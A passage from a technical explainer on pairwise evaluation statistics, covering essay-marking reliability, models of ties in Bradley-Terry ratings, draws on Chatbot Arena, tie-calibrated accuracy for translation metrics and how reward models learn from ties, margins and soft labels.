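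Stopping as soon as a difference appears significant also produces false positives, because each check is another chance for random error to pass the significance threshold. If two outputs are equally good and an analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Sequential testing methods prevent this increase by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

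### Reliability in the marking of school essays

Education researchers have for years graded essays by pairwise comparison, which they call *comparative judgement*. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that the largest platform, No More Marking, asks schools to make 1,000 comparisons for every 100 essays, so each essay appears in 20.

The usual measure of quality is *scale separation reliability*, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays:

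SSR = (*V*_obs − *V*_err) / *V*_obs

Scale separation reliability (SSR) is 1 − *V*_err/*V*_obs, where *V*_obs is the variance of the fitted scores and *V*_err is their average squared standard error. An SSR of 1 means no random error. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of hints for beginning programmers, treats 0.7 as sufficient and reports 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60 for its four tasks. Advocates of adaptive pairing have often reported values above 0.9. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes research in which SSR closely matched the agreement between rankings from two halves of a group of judges.

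Reliability can be high even when the judges haven't separated neighbouring essays. In Hamilton and Tawn's simulations, the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, or about 350 Elo points. With an SSR of 0.9, each estimated score has a standard error of about 0.67. Two scores differ significantly only if they are at least about 1.85 apart, a gap at which judges would prefer the better essay 86% of the time. The reliability is high because the set includes very good and very bad essays. A set of similar essays with the same standard error would have a much lower SSR.

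Language-model judges can reach a high reliability with few verdicts. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges evaluated six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. The correlation between them was 0.71 when they compared replies directly and 0.36 when they scored replies separately. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* verdicts from the reliability *r* of one:

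*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reaching 0.8 would take about 1.6 verdicts per reply with comparisons and seven with separate scores. These figures are for the replies as a whole, and separating the two closest may take far more verdicts.

Adaptive pairing can also inflate SSR. If all the essays were equally good and judges picked winners at random, some essays would still win their first few comparisons by luck. Adaptive pairing would then match these essays with each other. An essay that won half of these later comparisons would keep its high score, because its opponents also had high scores. With random pairing, it would meet average opponents, and winning half of those comparisons would pull its score back towards the middle. Adaptive pairing therefore spreads the scores too widely, and the SSR calculation counts some of the extra spread as real differences between essays.

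*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes a study by Bramley and Vitello in which one group of examiners judged 150 exam essays using adaptive pairs and another judged the same essays using random pairs. Hamilton and Tawn report that concerns from this study and Bramley's earlier work led the platform Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

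Hamilton and Tawn think better estimation could make adaptive pairing usable. They simulated assessments of 100 essays with 20 comparisons each, using either random pairs or a Swiss tournament, which matches essays with similar numbers of wins. They tested four ways of pulling extreme scores towards the middle. All four greatly reduced bias with random pairs, but only one worked with the Swiss tournament.

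Judging by the formulas, this is because No More Marking's usual correction depends on an essay's share of wins. A Swiss tournament pushes most essays towards winning half their comparisons, so the correction changes their scores little. The method that worked depends on an essay's estimated chance of beating every other essay in the set, so it still lowers an inflated score when the essay has won only half its comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn removed most of the remaining bias with a bootstrap correction, which worked across different distributions of essay quality and both ways of choosing pairs.

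## How ties are modelled and what they mean

The Bradley-Terry model allows only two results, a win for A or a win for B. When raters can also declare a tie, the analyst has to decide how ties affect the scores. That choice matters most for close outputs if most of their votes are ties.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

Suppose 100 people compare summaries A and B. Twelve prefer A, eight prefer B, and 80 call it a tie. One shortcut drops the ties and fits the model to the other 20 votes. A wins 60% of those, which puts it 70 Elo points ahead. The other shortcut counts each tie as half a win for each summary. This gives A 12 + 40 = 52 wins out of 100, a lead of 14 points.

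Excluding ties gives the larger lead, which describes only the people who have a preference. If each tie instead counts as half a win for each output, the lead is smaller and matches the expected result if everybody had to choose and the undecided flipped coins. A score based on half-wins also doesn't show whether people were undecided or firmly split.

Both shortcuts give equally strong evidence that A is better, with a lead of about 0.9 standard errors, because all of that evidence comes from the 12 to 8 split. But they can lead to different conclusions about whether the summaries are equivalent. With 400 votes in the same proportions, counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 52%, with a 90% interval from 50.2% to 53.8%. That lies inside the limits for a gap of 30 Elo points, so the summaries pass the equivalence test. Dropping the ties gives an interval from 51% to 69%, so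 they fail.

Dropping ties and counting each one as half a win always agree on which output leads in a direct match, but they can produce different rankings when outputs face a common opponent. Suppose A beats C 30 to 10 with 60 ties, and B beats C 65 to 35 with none. If the analyst drops the ties, A wins 75% of its comparisons with C and B wins 65%, so A ranks first. With half-wins, A falls to 60% and B ranks first. Which ranking is better depends on why A and C tied so often. The ties are good evidence that A isn't far above C if they happened because the two are close in quality, but much weaker evidence if people happened to compare them on easy prompts, where almost any answer would do.

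Frequent ties also mean that a study needs more comparisons. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared programs that classify text and counted ties as half-wins. On one dataset, rounding the programs' outputs to yes or no made 88% of the comparisons ties. They concluded that with so many ties, Bradley-Terry scores hardly separate the programs and need many comparisons to stabilize. Detecting a 60 to 40 preference takes about 200 votes that have a winner, so with 88% ties it would take about 1,670 votes in total. On another dataset, where about two-thirds of comparisons were ties, the ranking stayed stable.

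### Models with a tie parameter

Instead of using a shortcut, an analyst can give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a rater declares a tie when the difference between two impressions is smaller than a threshold, η. With θ = e^η, their model is

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (θπ_A + π_B)

P(tie) = π_Aπ_B(θ² − 1) / [(π_A + θπ_B)(θπ_A + π_B)]

where π_A and π_B are the outputs' strengths, as before. Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third option whose strength depends on the strengths of both outputs:

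P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

The parameters θ and ν control how common ties are. Setting θ to 1 or ν to 0 rules ties out and leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Two equally strong outputs tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in the Rao-Kupper model and ν/(ν + 2) in Davidson's, so they tie a third of the time when θ = 2 or ν = 1.

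Suppose A is four times as strong as B. With θ = 2, the Rao-Kupper model gives A a 4/(4 + 2) = 67% chance of winning and B a 1/(1 + 8) = 11% chance, which leaves 22% for a tie. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, a win for A has weight 4, a win for B has weight 1 and a tie has weight √(4 × 1) = 2, so the probabilities are 4/7 (57%), 1/7 (14%) and 2/7 (29%).

| Strength of A to B | Elo gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
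|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 70 | 43% / 32% / 25% | 40% / 33% / 27% |
| 4 to 1 | 241 | 67% / 22% / 11% | 57% / 29% / 14% |

Ties become rarer only slowly as the gap between two outputs grows. A pair 70 points apart ties almost as often as an equal pair, so a single tie is very weak evidence that two outputs are equal rather than merely close. Both models assume that one parameter fits every rater, but when experts compared Chinese paintings, some declared ties far more often than others.

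When Davidson's model is fitted by maximum likelihood, each output's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal its actual wins plus half its actual ties. If every pair meets equally often, the model therefore ranks outputs in the same order as counting each tie as half a win. In the example with the common opponent, it ranks B first because it has one tie parameter for all pairs and so fits the 60 ties largely by placing A close to C.

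If each pair has its own tie parameter instead, the model can match every pair's tie rate exactly, whatever the gap between the two outputs' scores. The scores then come out the same as if the analyst had dropped the ties, and A ranks first. So the more freely the tie rate can vary between pairs, the less a tie counts as evidence that two outputs are close.

### A tie rate for each pair of chatbots

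Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, developed a compromise between these two extremes. They had 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. The votes covered 3,455 pairs of models, and a free parameter for each would have risked fitting noise. Their *factored tie model* builds each pair's threshold from a smaller set of numbers:

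η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

Here *g*_i is a list of *k* numbers that the fit estimates for model *i*, and φ_j is a list of *k* constants fixed in advance for model *j*. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. With *k* = 10, there are 1,290 tie parameters for the 129 models. The table shows how well the Rao-Kupper version fitted the votes. The tie errors are root-mean-square errors in the predicted number of ties per pair, with more weight on pairs with many votes.

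| Tie parameters | Log loss | Tie error on the fitted votes | Tie error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 1.0095 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Factored, *k* = 10 | 1.0055 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Factored, *k* = 20 | 1.0050 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

With *k* = 10, the model halved the tie error on held-out votes, so some pairs do tie more often than their scores predict. With *k* = 20, it fitted the training votes even better but lost nearly all of the improvement on held-out votes, a typical sign of overfitting. The roughly hundredfold reduction in error that Ameli and colleagues report is for each chatbot's overall tie rate, where errors against different opponents can cancel out. For individual pairs, the error on the fitted votes fell about sixfold.

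The improvement in log loss is small. Always predicting the overall shares of wins, losses and ties would give a log loss of about 1.055. Using the scores and one shared tie parameter reduces that by 0.045, and the factored model reduces it by at most another 0.0045.

Adding tie parameters hardly changed the ranking. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 models, with and without tie parameters, and the Kendall correlation between any two of the rankings was at least 0.96, so at least 98% of the pairs of chatbots were in the same order. Up to about 165 pairs could still be in a different order, probably ones with close scores. Most of the changes were lower down the ranking, and the top chatbots kept their places. Allowing the noise to differ between chatbots affected the order more than the tie parameters did.

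### What a draw on Arena means

If some pairs tie more often than their scores predict, something besides close scores must be causing ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that the cause is largely the prompt. When a question is very easy, both models will probably answer it well, even if one is much better in general.

In Elo, a draw counts as evidence that the two models are equal. With *K* = 32, a model rated 1100 that draws with one rated 1000 loses about 4.5 points, and its opponent gains them. Tang and colleagues tested whether updating ratings after draws makes them more accurate. They used three public datasets in which draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes: LMArena, with 106,000 votes on 55 text models; SearchArena, with 24,000 votes on 13 systems that search for information; and VisionArena, with 30,000 votes on 17 models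 that accept images.

The researchers went through each dataset in order and predicted every vote from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning differed by less than a set margin, which they tuned on the first 5% of the votes. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy. They kept the margin that worked best with draw updates, so the tuning didn't favour skipping those updates.

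Skipping rating updates after draws raised accuracy for all four rating systems. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each vote, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The gains were statistically significant in 18 of 23 cases. The absolute gains were small. Elo's accuracy on VisionArena rose from 42.8% to 45.1%, one of the largest changes, while TrueSkill's on SearchArena rose from 46.86% to 46.90%. As a control, the researchers skipped the same number of updates at random, which barely changed accuracy.

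Tang and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the prompts in 3,000 LMArena votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, which would raise a usual draw rate of 35% to about 48%. They were 1.35 times as likely as usual on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity, which have a definite answer. The most subjective prompts had fewer draws than usual. Draws were not significantly more likely on the hardest prompts, although both models might be expected to fail on them.

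Draws had very little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. The researchers grouped all 106,000 votes by the gap between the ratings and found that draws were about equally common in every group except the 10% of votes with the largest gaps, where they were slightly less common (risk ratio 0.89 to 0.96). They concluded that most draws don't show that two models are equal.

An effect of the prompt is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. It depends on labels from one language model, with no reported check against human labels, and only the extreme ratings stood out. Easy prompts also often end in a win for one side.

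The other two results are compatible with draws that depend on closeness. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, a gap of 200 Elo points lowers the tie rate only from 33% to 30%, a risk ratio of 0.90. If the largest gaps in LMArena are around that size, the model predicts almost exactly what Tang and colleagues found. The Rao-Kupper model predicts a larger drop, to 25%, so the result may be stronger evidence against that model than against the idea that closely rated language models draw more often.

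Ignoring draws could also improve Elo ratings even if Davidson's model were exactly right. A draw between two close models gives almost no evidence about which one is better, but each update reduces the weight of older votes, including the more informative wins and losses. If a third of the votes are draws, a standard approximation shows that ignoring them makes the rating gap between two close models about 22% larger relative to its random error. Skipping updates at random doesn't have this benefit, because it discards wins and losses too. This may be why Elo gained the most, since Glicko-2 and TrueSkill adjust the size of their updates to how uncertain each rating is. A leaderboard that fits all its votes at once wouldn't necessarily benefit from ignoring draws.

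Tang and colleagues study models rather than individual answers, and a draw can mean something different for each. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France, a draw is good evidence that their answers are equally good but poor evidence that the chatbots are. Someone ranking answers to one prompt has reason to keep the draw, while someone ranking chatbots might let the tie parameter depend on the prompt, so that draws on easy prompts count for less. Tang and colleagues recommend taking the prompt's properties into account but didn't test a rating system that does so.

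### Scoring a judge when people call ties

Ties also complicate testing an automatic judge against human verdicts. If people call two outputs equal and the judge prefers one, researchers can count that as an error or leave the pair out. If they leave it out, the judge's score doesn't fall when it reports a difference that people didn't find.

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem early, because good systems often produce translations with no errors. They call their automatic judges *metrics*, and a yearly conference, WMT, tests metrics against human scores. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied the 2022 data, in which expert translators marked the errors in each translation and a formula turned them into a score. For English to German, 53% of pairs of translations of the same text had tied human scores. In three-quarters of those ties, neither translation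 had any errors.

Two leading metrics, Metric-X and COMET-22, are neural networks trained to predict a score on a continuous scale. They tied on at most 1.3% of pairs of translations in any of the three language pairs tested. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts a language model for a score, tied on 47% to 70%.

The usual measure of agreement was some version of Kendall's correlation, which compares the human and automatic rankings pair by pair. None of the versions in use gave a metric credit for a correct tie. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six items:

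| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First metric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second metric | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The six items form 15 pairs, and the human scores are tied in six of those pairs. The first metric matches all six ties and orders eight of the other nine pairs correctly, reversing only items 5 and 6. The second metric orders all nine correctly but gives different scores to the items in all six tied pairs. Three versions of Kendall's correlation that WMT had used nevertheless give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78.

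Deutsch and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the share of pairs on which the metric gives the same verdict as the humans, with a tie as one of three possible verdicts:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

The first metric scores 14/15, or 0.93, and the second 9/15, or 0.60.

The new measure also prevents a metric from improving its result by giving tied scores to translations of texts that are hard to judge. This was possible because some versions of Kendall's correlation are undefined when a metric gives every translation of a text the same score, and WMT left such texts out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few broad bands, its correlation rose substantially, partly because fewer texts counted.

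### Tie calibration

Tie-aware accuracy unfairly penalises metrics with continuous scores, because those scores almost never tie. On the English-to-German data, Metric-X scored 0.325, while a useless metric that labelled every pair a tie scored 0.534.

Deutsch and colleagues propose *tie calibration*, which treats two outputs as tied if their scores differ by no more than a threshold, ε. The procedure sorts all the pairs by score difference, raises ε from zero one observed difference at a time, recalculates the accuracy at each step, and keeps the ε with the highest accuracy. This threshold has much the same role as η in the Rao-Kupper model, except that the procedure chooses ε to match human ties as well as possible.

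In the six-item example, setting ε to 1 turns the second metric's five neighbouring pairs into ties. Three of these ties are correct, but the metric had already ordered the other two pairs correctly, so the number of correct pairs rises from 9 to 10. No other threshold does better, so the metric's calibrated accuracy is 0.67. The first metric does best with ε at zero, so its accuracy stays at 0.93. Calibration therefore helps a metric only to the extent that small differences in its scores correspond to human ties.

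On the real data, calibration raised Metric-X's accuracy from 0.325 to 0.605, the best result of any metric for English to German but only seven points above the metric that always predicts a tie. High accuracy can also come mainly from recognising pairs of error-free translations. At almost every threshold, COMET-22 was better at predicting ties than at ordering the other pairs correctly. Reporting accuracy separately for tied and untied pairs would therefore help show whether a judge can order close outputs. Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 has a separate subset for equally good answers.

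A threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. For one metric on English to German, using a threshold chosen on the 2021 data lowered accuracy on the 2022 data by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, the share of ties in the human ratings had risen from 23% to 41%, and the 2021 threshold worked poorly on the 2022 data. Deutsch and colleagues therefore choose ε on the test data itself. That is reasonable for comparing metrics, since all get the same advantage, but a developer deciding whether two new outputs are tied has no human judgments to calibrate the threshold.

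Ties defined by a threshold also aren't transitive. With ε = 1, a score of 1 ties with 2, and 2 ties with 3, but 1 doesn't tie with 3. So we can use the threshold to judge single pairs, but not to sort a set of outputs into groups of equals.

The human ties need some caution because they come from equal error scores, not from anyone judging the translations equally good. Two translations without errors get the same score even if one reads much better. Under a common weighting, a translation with five minor errors also ties with one that has a single major error, although readers may well prefer one of them.

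### Whether WMT still uses it

WMT still used tie-calibrated accuracy as its main measure for individual translations in 2025 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The best metric, YiSi-1, which uses embeddings to compare a translation with its reference, averaged 0.558 over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking whole translation systems but scored only 0.489 on individual translations, slightly below the 0.494 of a control metric that reads the translation without the original text and so can't check whether the meaning is right.

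The 2025 data probably had far fewer human ties than the 2022 data. Another control metric uses only the original text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. Its accuracy, which averaged 0.193, should therefore equal the share of human ties. Lavie and colleagues describe two changes that would reduce ties. For most languages, annotators scored translations on a slider from 0 to 100, and only for the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently. Choosing texts this way saves effort when the aim is to distinguish systems, but it removes many of the near-equivalent translations needed to test whether a metric predicts ties correctly.

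WMT (2026) lists a separate task for detecting error-free translations, which produced most of the human ties in the 2022 data. Other evaluations never adopted tie calibration. For example, IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, which tests metrics for translated speech, uses a version of Kendall's correlation.

One of the inventors of tie calibration has since proposed an alternative that needs no threshold. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) correlates the metric's score differences with the human score differences over all pairs of translations of the same text. When the human scores tie, a small difference between the metric's scores hardly affects the correlation, while a large one lowers it more.

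## How preference models learn, and how they score equally good answers

A Bradley-Terry fit gives scores only to outputs that judges have compared. A preference model can also score an output that nobody has judged, because it learns to predict scores from text. Developers usually start with a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. The network converts a prompt and one output together into a long list of numbers, *h*. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, *r* = *w* · *h*.

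For each comparison in the training data, the network scores the output that the rater chose and the one that the rater rejected. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

*L* = −log σ(*d*), where *d* = *r*_chosen − *r*_rejected

and σ is the logistic function. Since σ(*d*) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's verdict, reducing the total loss makes the observed votes more probable, as in an ordinary fit. But here one set of network weights produces every score, so a vote on one pair also changes the scores of other outputs.

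The gradient determines how strongly each vote pushes the two scores apart:

d*L*/d*d* = −(1 − σ(*d*))

The size of the push, 1 − σ(*d*), is the probability that the model gave to the verdict the rater didn't choose.

| Difference *d* | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

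In the last layer, the weights *w* change in proportion to (1 − σ(*d*)) (*h*_chosen − *h*_rejected), so anything the two outputs have in common cancels. Two paraphrases have nearly the same *h*, so a single vote on them changes the weights very little, and only because of small differences such as formatting or tone. If thousands of such votes mostly favor the same formatting or tone, the small changes add up.

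### Toss-ups

Suppose many raters label the same pair, and a share *p* of them prefer A. If *d* is now A's score minus B's, the average gradient is σ(*d*) − *p*. It is zero when *d* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the score difference settles at the log-odds of the vote. If the raters split evenly, A and B end up with equal scores.

When a pair has only one label, the loss has the same form whether raters would split evenly or agree unanimously. It keeps falling as the chosen output's score rises, and the label doesn't show that the next rater might have chosen the other output. Such disagreement is common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators preferred different outputs for 45.6% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several judgments per pair.

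Single labels can still teach a model that outputs are close in quality if the training data contain many similar pairs. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, and the only difference within each pair is that one answer has a bulleted list. If raters choose at random, about half the labels will favour the list, and their opposing effects on the score will cancel. But if raters who can't decide choose the list 55% of the time, the loss is lowest when a list adds 0.20 to an answer's score, so the model learns how raters break ties.

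A large network can also memorise individual labels, reducing the loss on random votes almost to zero by fitting accidental details of each pair. It may then give equally good new answers different scores because of those details.

### Data from picking the best draft

The way developers choose pairs also affects how far apart the scores end up. Often they generate *N* drafts, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a model trained on such data with the Bradley-Terry loss learns when the judge never makes a mistake. Such a judge gives the same verdict every time a pair comes up, however small the difference in quality, so the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows. The gap stays finite only because the network is limited or training stops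 early.

The mathematics is simpler if the rejected output is a fresh draft rather than one from the same batch. When there are many possible drafts, the learned score is then approximately

*r* = (*N* − 1) log *F* + constant

where *F* is the share of drafts that are no better than this one. Take two answers, one better than 80% of drafts and the other better than 90%. With *N* = 2, their scores differ by 0.12, which corresponds to a 53% preference. With *N* = 16, they differ by 1.77, or an 85% preference. The order is right in both cases, but whether the answers look nearly tied depends on how many drafts the developer generated.

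If the developer always pairs the best of *N* drafts with the worst, a large *N* also leaves few comparisons between middling answers, so the model gets little training on close pairs. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, larger *N* gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher with *N* = 2 than with *N* = 8. They didn't see this reversal with replies from a real language model. There, 2,048 comparisons with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with *N* = 2, but required twice as many drafts.

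### Reading both outputs together

A network that reads both outputs together can represent circular preferences, unlike a model that scores one output at a time, because it produces a preference probability for each pair. It can also detect when the two answers give conflicting dates, which may be hard to do when scoring each answer separately.

Developers can cancel any position bias by running such a network in both orders and averaging the two probabilities for A. But comparing every pair of 16 drafts this way takes 240 runs, while a scoring model needs 16. Developers also have to turn the results into a ranking, for example by averaging each draft's chances of beating the others, and this discards any cycles.

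An option that takes less compute is to have the network process each output once but produce two numbers instead of one. If A gets (*a*₁, *a*₂) and B gets (*b*₁, *b*₂), the preference probability could be σ(*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁). Three outputs whose pairs are evenly spaced around the unit circle would then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

### Margins and soft labels

Some datasets record how much better the chosen output is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to use this information, all of which modify the standard loss.

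A *margin loss*, introduced with Meta's Llama 2, replaces the score difference *d* with *d* − *m*. The margin *m* is, for instance, 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A *weighted loss* multiplies the loss by a number from 1 to 3, so strong preferences count for more. Neither makes the model give close outputs equal scores. With a margin of zero, the margin loss is the ordinary loss, and a single "negligibly better" label for A still pushes A's score up without limit, though more weakly than a strong preference would.

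A *soft label* limits how far training pushes two scores apart. The developer treats "slightly better" as if 75% of people preferred the output, so training stops widening the gap when the scores differ by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. But how strongly one person prefers an output is different from how many people prefer it. Everyone might agree that one summary is slightly better because it omits a needless "Thanks!", while readers might split evenly over the two wedding-dress summaries, with each half strongly preferring a different one.

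Collecting several labels per pair gives the actual share, but it means covering fewer pairs for the same money. Padmakumar and colleagues tried a substitute in *Beyond the Binary*. They had the language model Llama 3 70B judge each training pair 10 times and set the margin from its votes:

*m* = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A 10 to 0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7 to 3 vote gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. Disputed pairs therefore again get the ordinary loss at close to full strength. The margin also exaggerates firm preferences. If 90% of raters prefer A and the synthetic vote is 9 to 1, the loss is lowest at a score difference of about 2.9, which corresponds to a 95% preference. Ten votes from one model measure how much that model's verdicts vary, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

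The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of 10 would prefer each output, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the preference model's prediction. The errors below are average differences between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pairs | Number | Correlation, ordinary loss | Correlation, with margins | Error, ordinary loss | Error, with margins |
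|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| One right answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.652 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Not paraphrases | 124 | 0.640 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.219 |

Padmakumar and colleagues say in their abstract that preference models correlate weakly with users' preferences both when prompts have several right answers and when the outputs are paraphrases. Their results support the first claim, since the correlation was 0.572 for such prompts and 0.802 for others, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance. There is little support for the second claim. The correlation was 0.631 for paraphrases and 0.640 for other pairs, and with only 26 paraphrases, the true correlation for paraphrases could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.82. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that the model's predictions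 were closer to the human estimates on paraphrases than on other pairs.

The margins slightly improved most results, despite their theoretical problems. Correlation rose most, from 0.251 to 0.384, in the category of pairs whose prompts had several right answers and came from datasets the model hadn't trained on. That category contains only 34 pairs.

### Learned thresholds

In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues proposed learning the meaning of labels such as "slightly better" from the data. They use the *ordered logit*, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. It divides the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each verdict, and training learns the thresholds between them along with the scores. For two outputs whose scores differ by *d*,

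P(verdict) = σ(upper threshold − *d*) − σ(lower threshold − *d*)

The middle interval, around zero, means "about equal". If the only verdicts are A, B and tie, this is the Rao-Kupper tie model, except that a network computes the scores.

In this model, a tie label pulls the two scores together with a force equal to the predicted chance that a rater favours A minus the predicted chance that a rater favours B. Suppose the middle interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and A's score is 1 higher than B's. The model then predicts a 62% chance that A wins and an 18% chance that B wins, so the force is 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44. If the scores are equal, the force is zero.

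The next table compares the losses on a pair with a single label of "slightly better". The ordered-logit thresholds are only for illustration.

| Loss | Setting | Push when scores are equal | Difference at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0.50 | never |
| Margin | *m* = 1 | 0.73 | never |
| Weighted | weight of 1 | 0.50 | never |
| Soft label | 75% | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Ordered logit | thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

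Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets with seven levels of preference, and tested them on two benchmarks. The version they recommend, which uses the same thresholds for both outputs, beat all three older methods in 7 of the 12 comparisons, which is a decent result against the best of three but not a consistent win.

The benchmarks may be poor tests of whether the model has learned the finer levels. When the researchers shifted every training label by one level, the average score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. If scores barely change after such shifts, the benchmark probably consists mostly of pairs with clear differences.

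Comparing the model's predictions with the levels people chose is a more direct test. On 448 held-out pairs, the model was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to an already trained model got within one level on at most 48.7% of pairs, so learning scores and thresholds together helped a lot. The paper's more prominent figure of about 85% within one level comes from validation data. Both within-one-level figures also include credit for vague predictions, since a model that always predicted "about equal" would be within one level on every pair that people called equal or slightly different.

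The paper also reports that the model's mistakes became much smaller. When it ranked the wrong output higher, the average score gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary loss. These gaps are comparable only if the two models use similar scales. Ordered-logit training penalizes large thresholds, because otherwise the scores and thresholds could grow together without limit, and this penalty probably shrinks all the score differences. The number of mistakes, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

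### Predicting a spread of scores

A preference model can also predict a range of scores for each answer. Wang and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise step by step into a result. Each run produces one possible score, and 32 runs show how widely the scores vary.

They compared these predictions with repeated human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43.5% of answers had ratings at least two points apart. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of the answers that received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of the answers whose ratings differed by a point or less. Separate clusters are therefore a weak sign that people disagree about a particular answer.

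We also can't work out how many people prefer A from the separate spreads of scores for A and B. Suppose half the raters are lenient and give A a 4 and B a 3, and the other half are strict and give A a 2 and B a 1. Every rater prefers A. But if we draw one score for A and one for B independently, A comes out ahead only 75% of the time, because we sometimes pair a strict rater's score for A with a lenient rater's score for B. Raters' offsets cause this problem too, and comparing the two outputs directly would avoid it.

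Wang and colleagues also trained a version on pairwise preferences alone. These data had no scores, so the team set targets that put the chosen output exactly one point above the rejected one in every pair. Near-ties therefore had the same target gap as clear wins.

### Naming a colour of the rainbow

Malik and colleagues included a direct test of equally good answers in RewardBench 2. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several right answers and several wrong ones. A model's result combines two checks:

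- Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.
- The gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

Suppose a model scores "red" at 2.0, "green" at 1.6, "blue" at 1.5 and "brown" at 0.2. It passes both checks, because the lowest-scoring right answer is 1.3 above "brown" and the right answers are within 0.5 of each other. If "red" scored 5.0 instead, the model would still pass the first check but fail the second.

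The checks depend only on relative gaps, so multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't affect the result. But "red" would then lead "blue" by 5 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means 99% of people prefer "red". A model can therefore do well on Ties while predicting near-unanimous preferences between equally good answers. A good result also doesn't mean the scores are safe to use in training, where their absolute size matters.

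These are some of the 2025 results. LMUnit, Claude and Gemini are language models that judge answers in text, and the others are preference models that output a score.

| Model | Average over all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Malik and colleagues' own Llama 3.1 70B model | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
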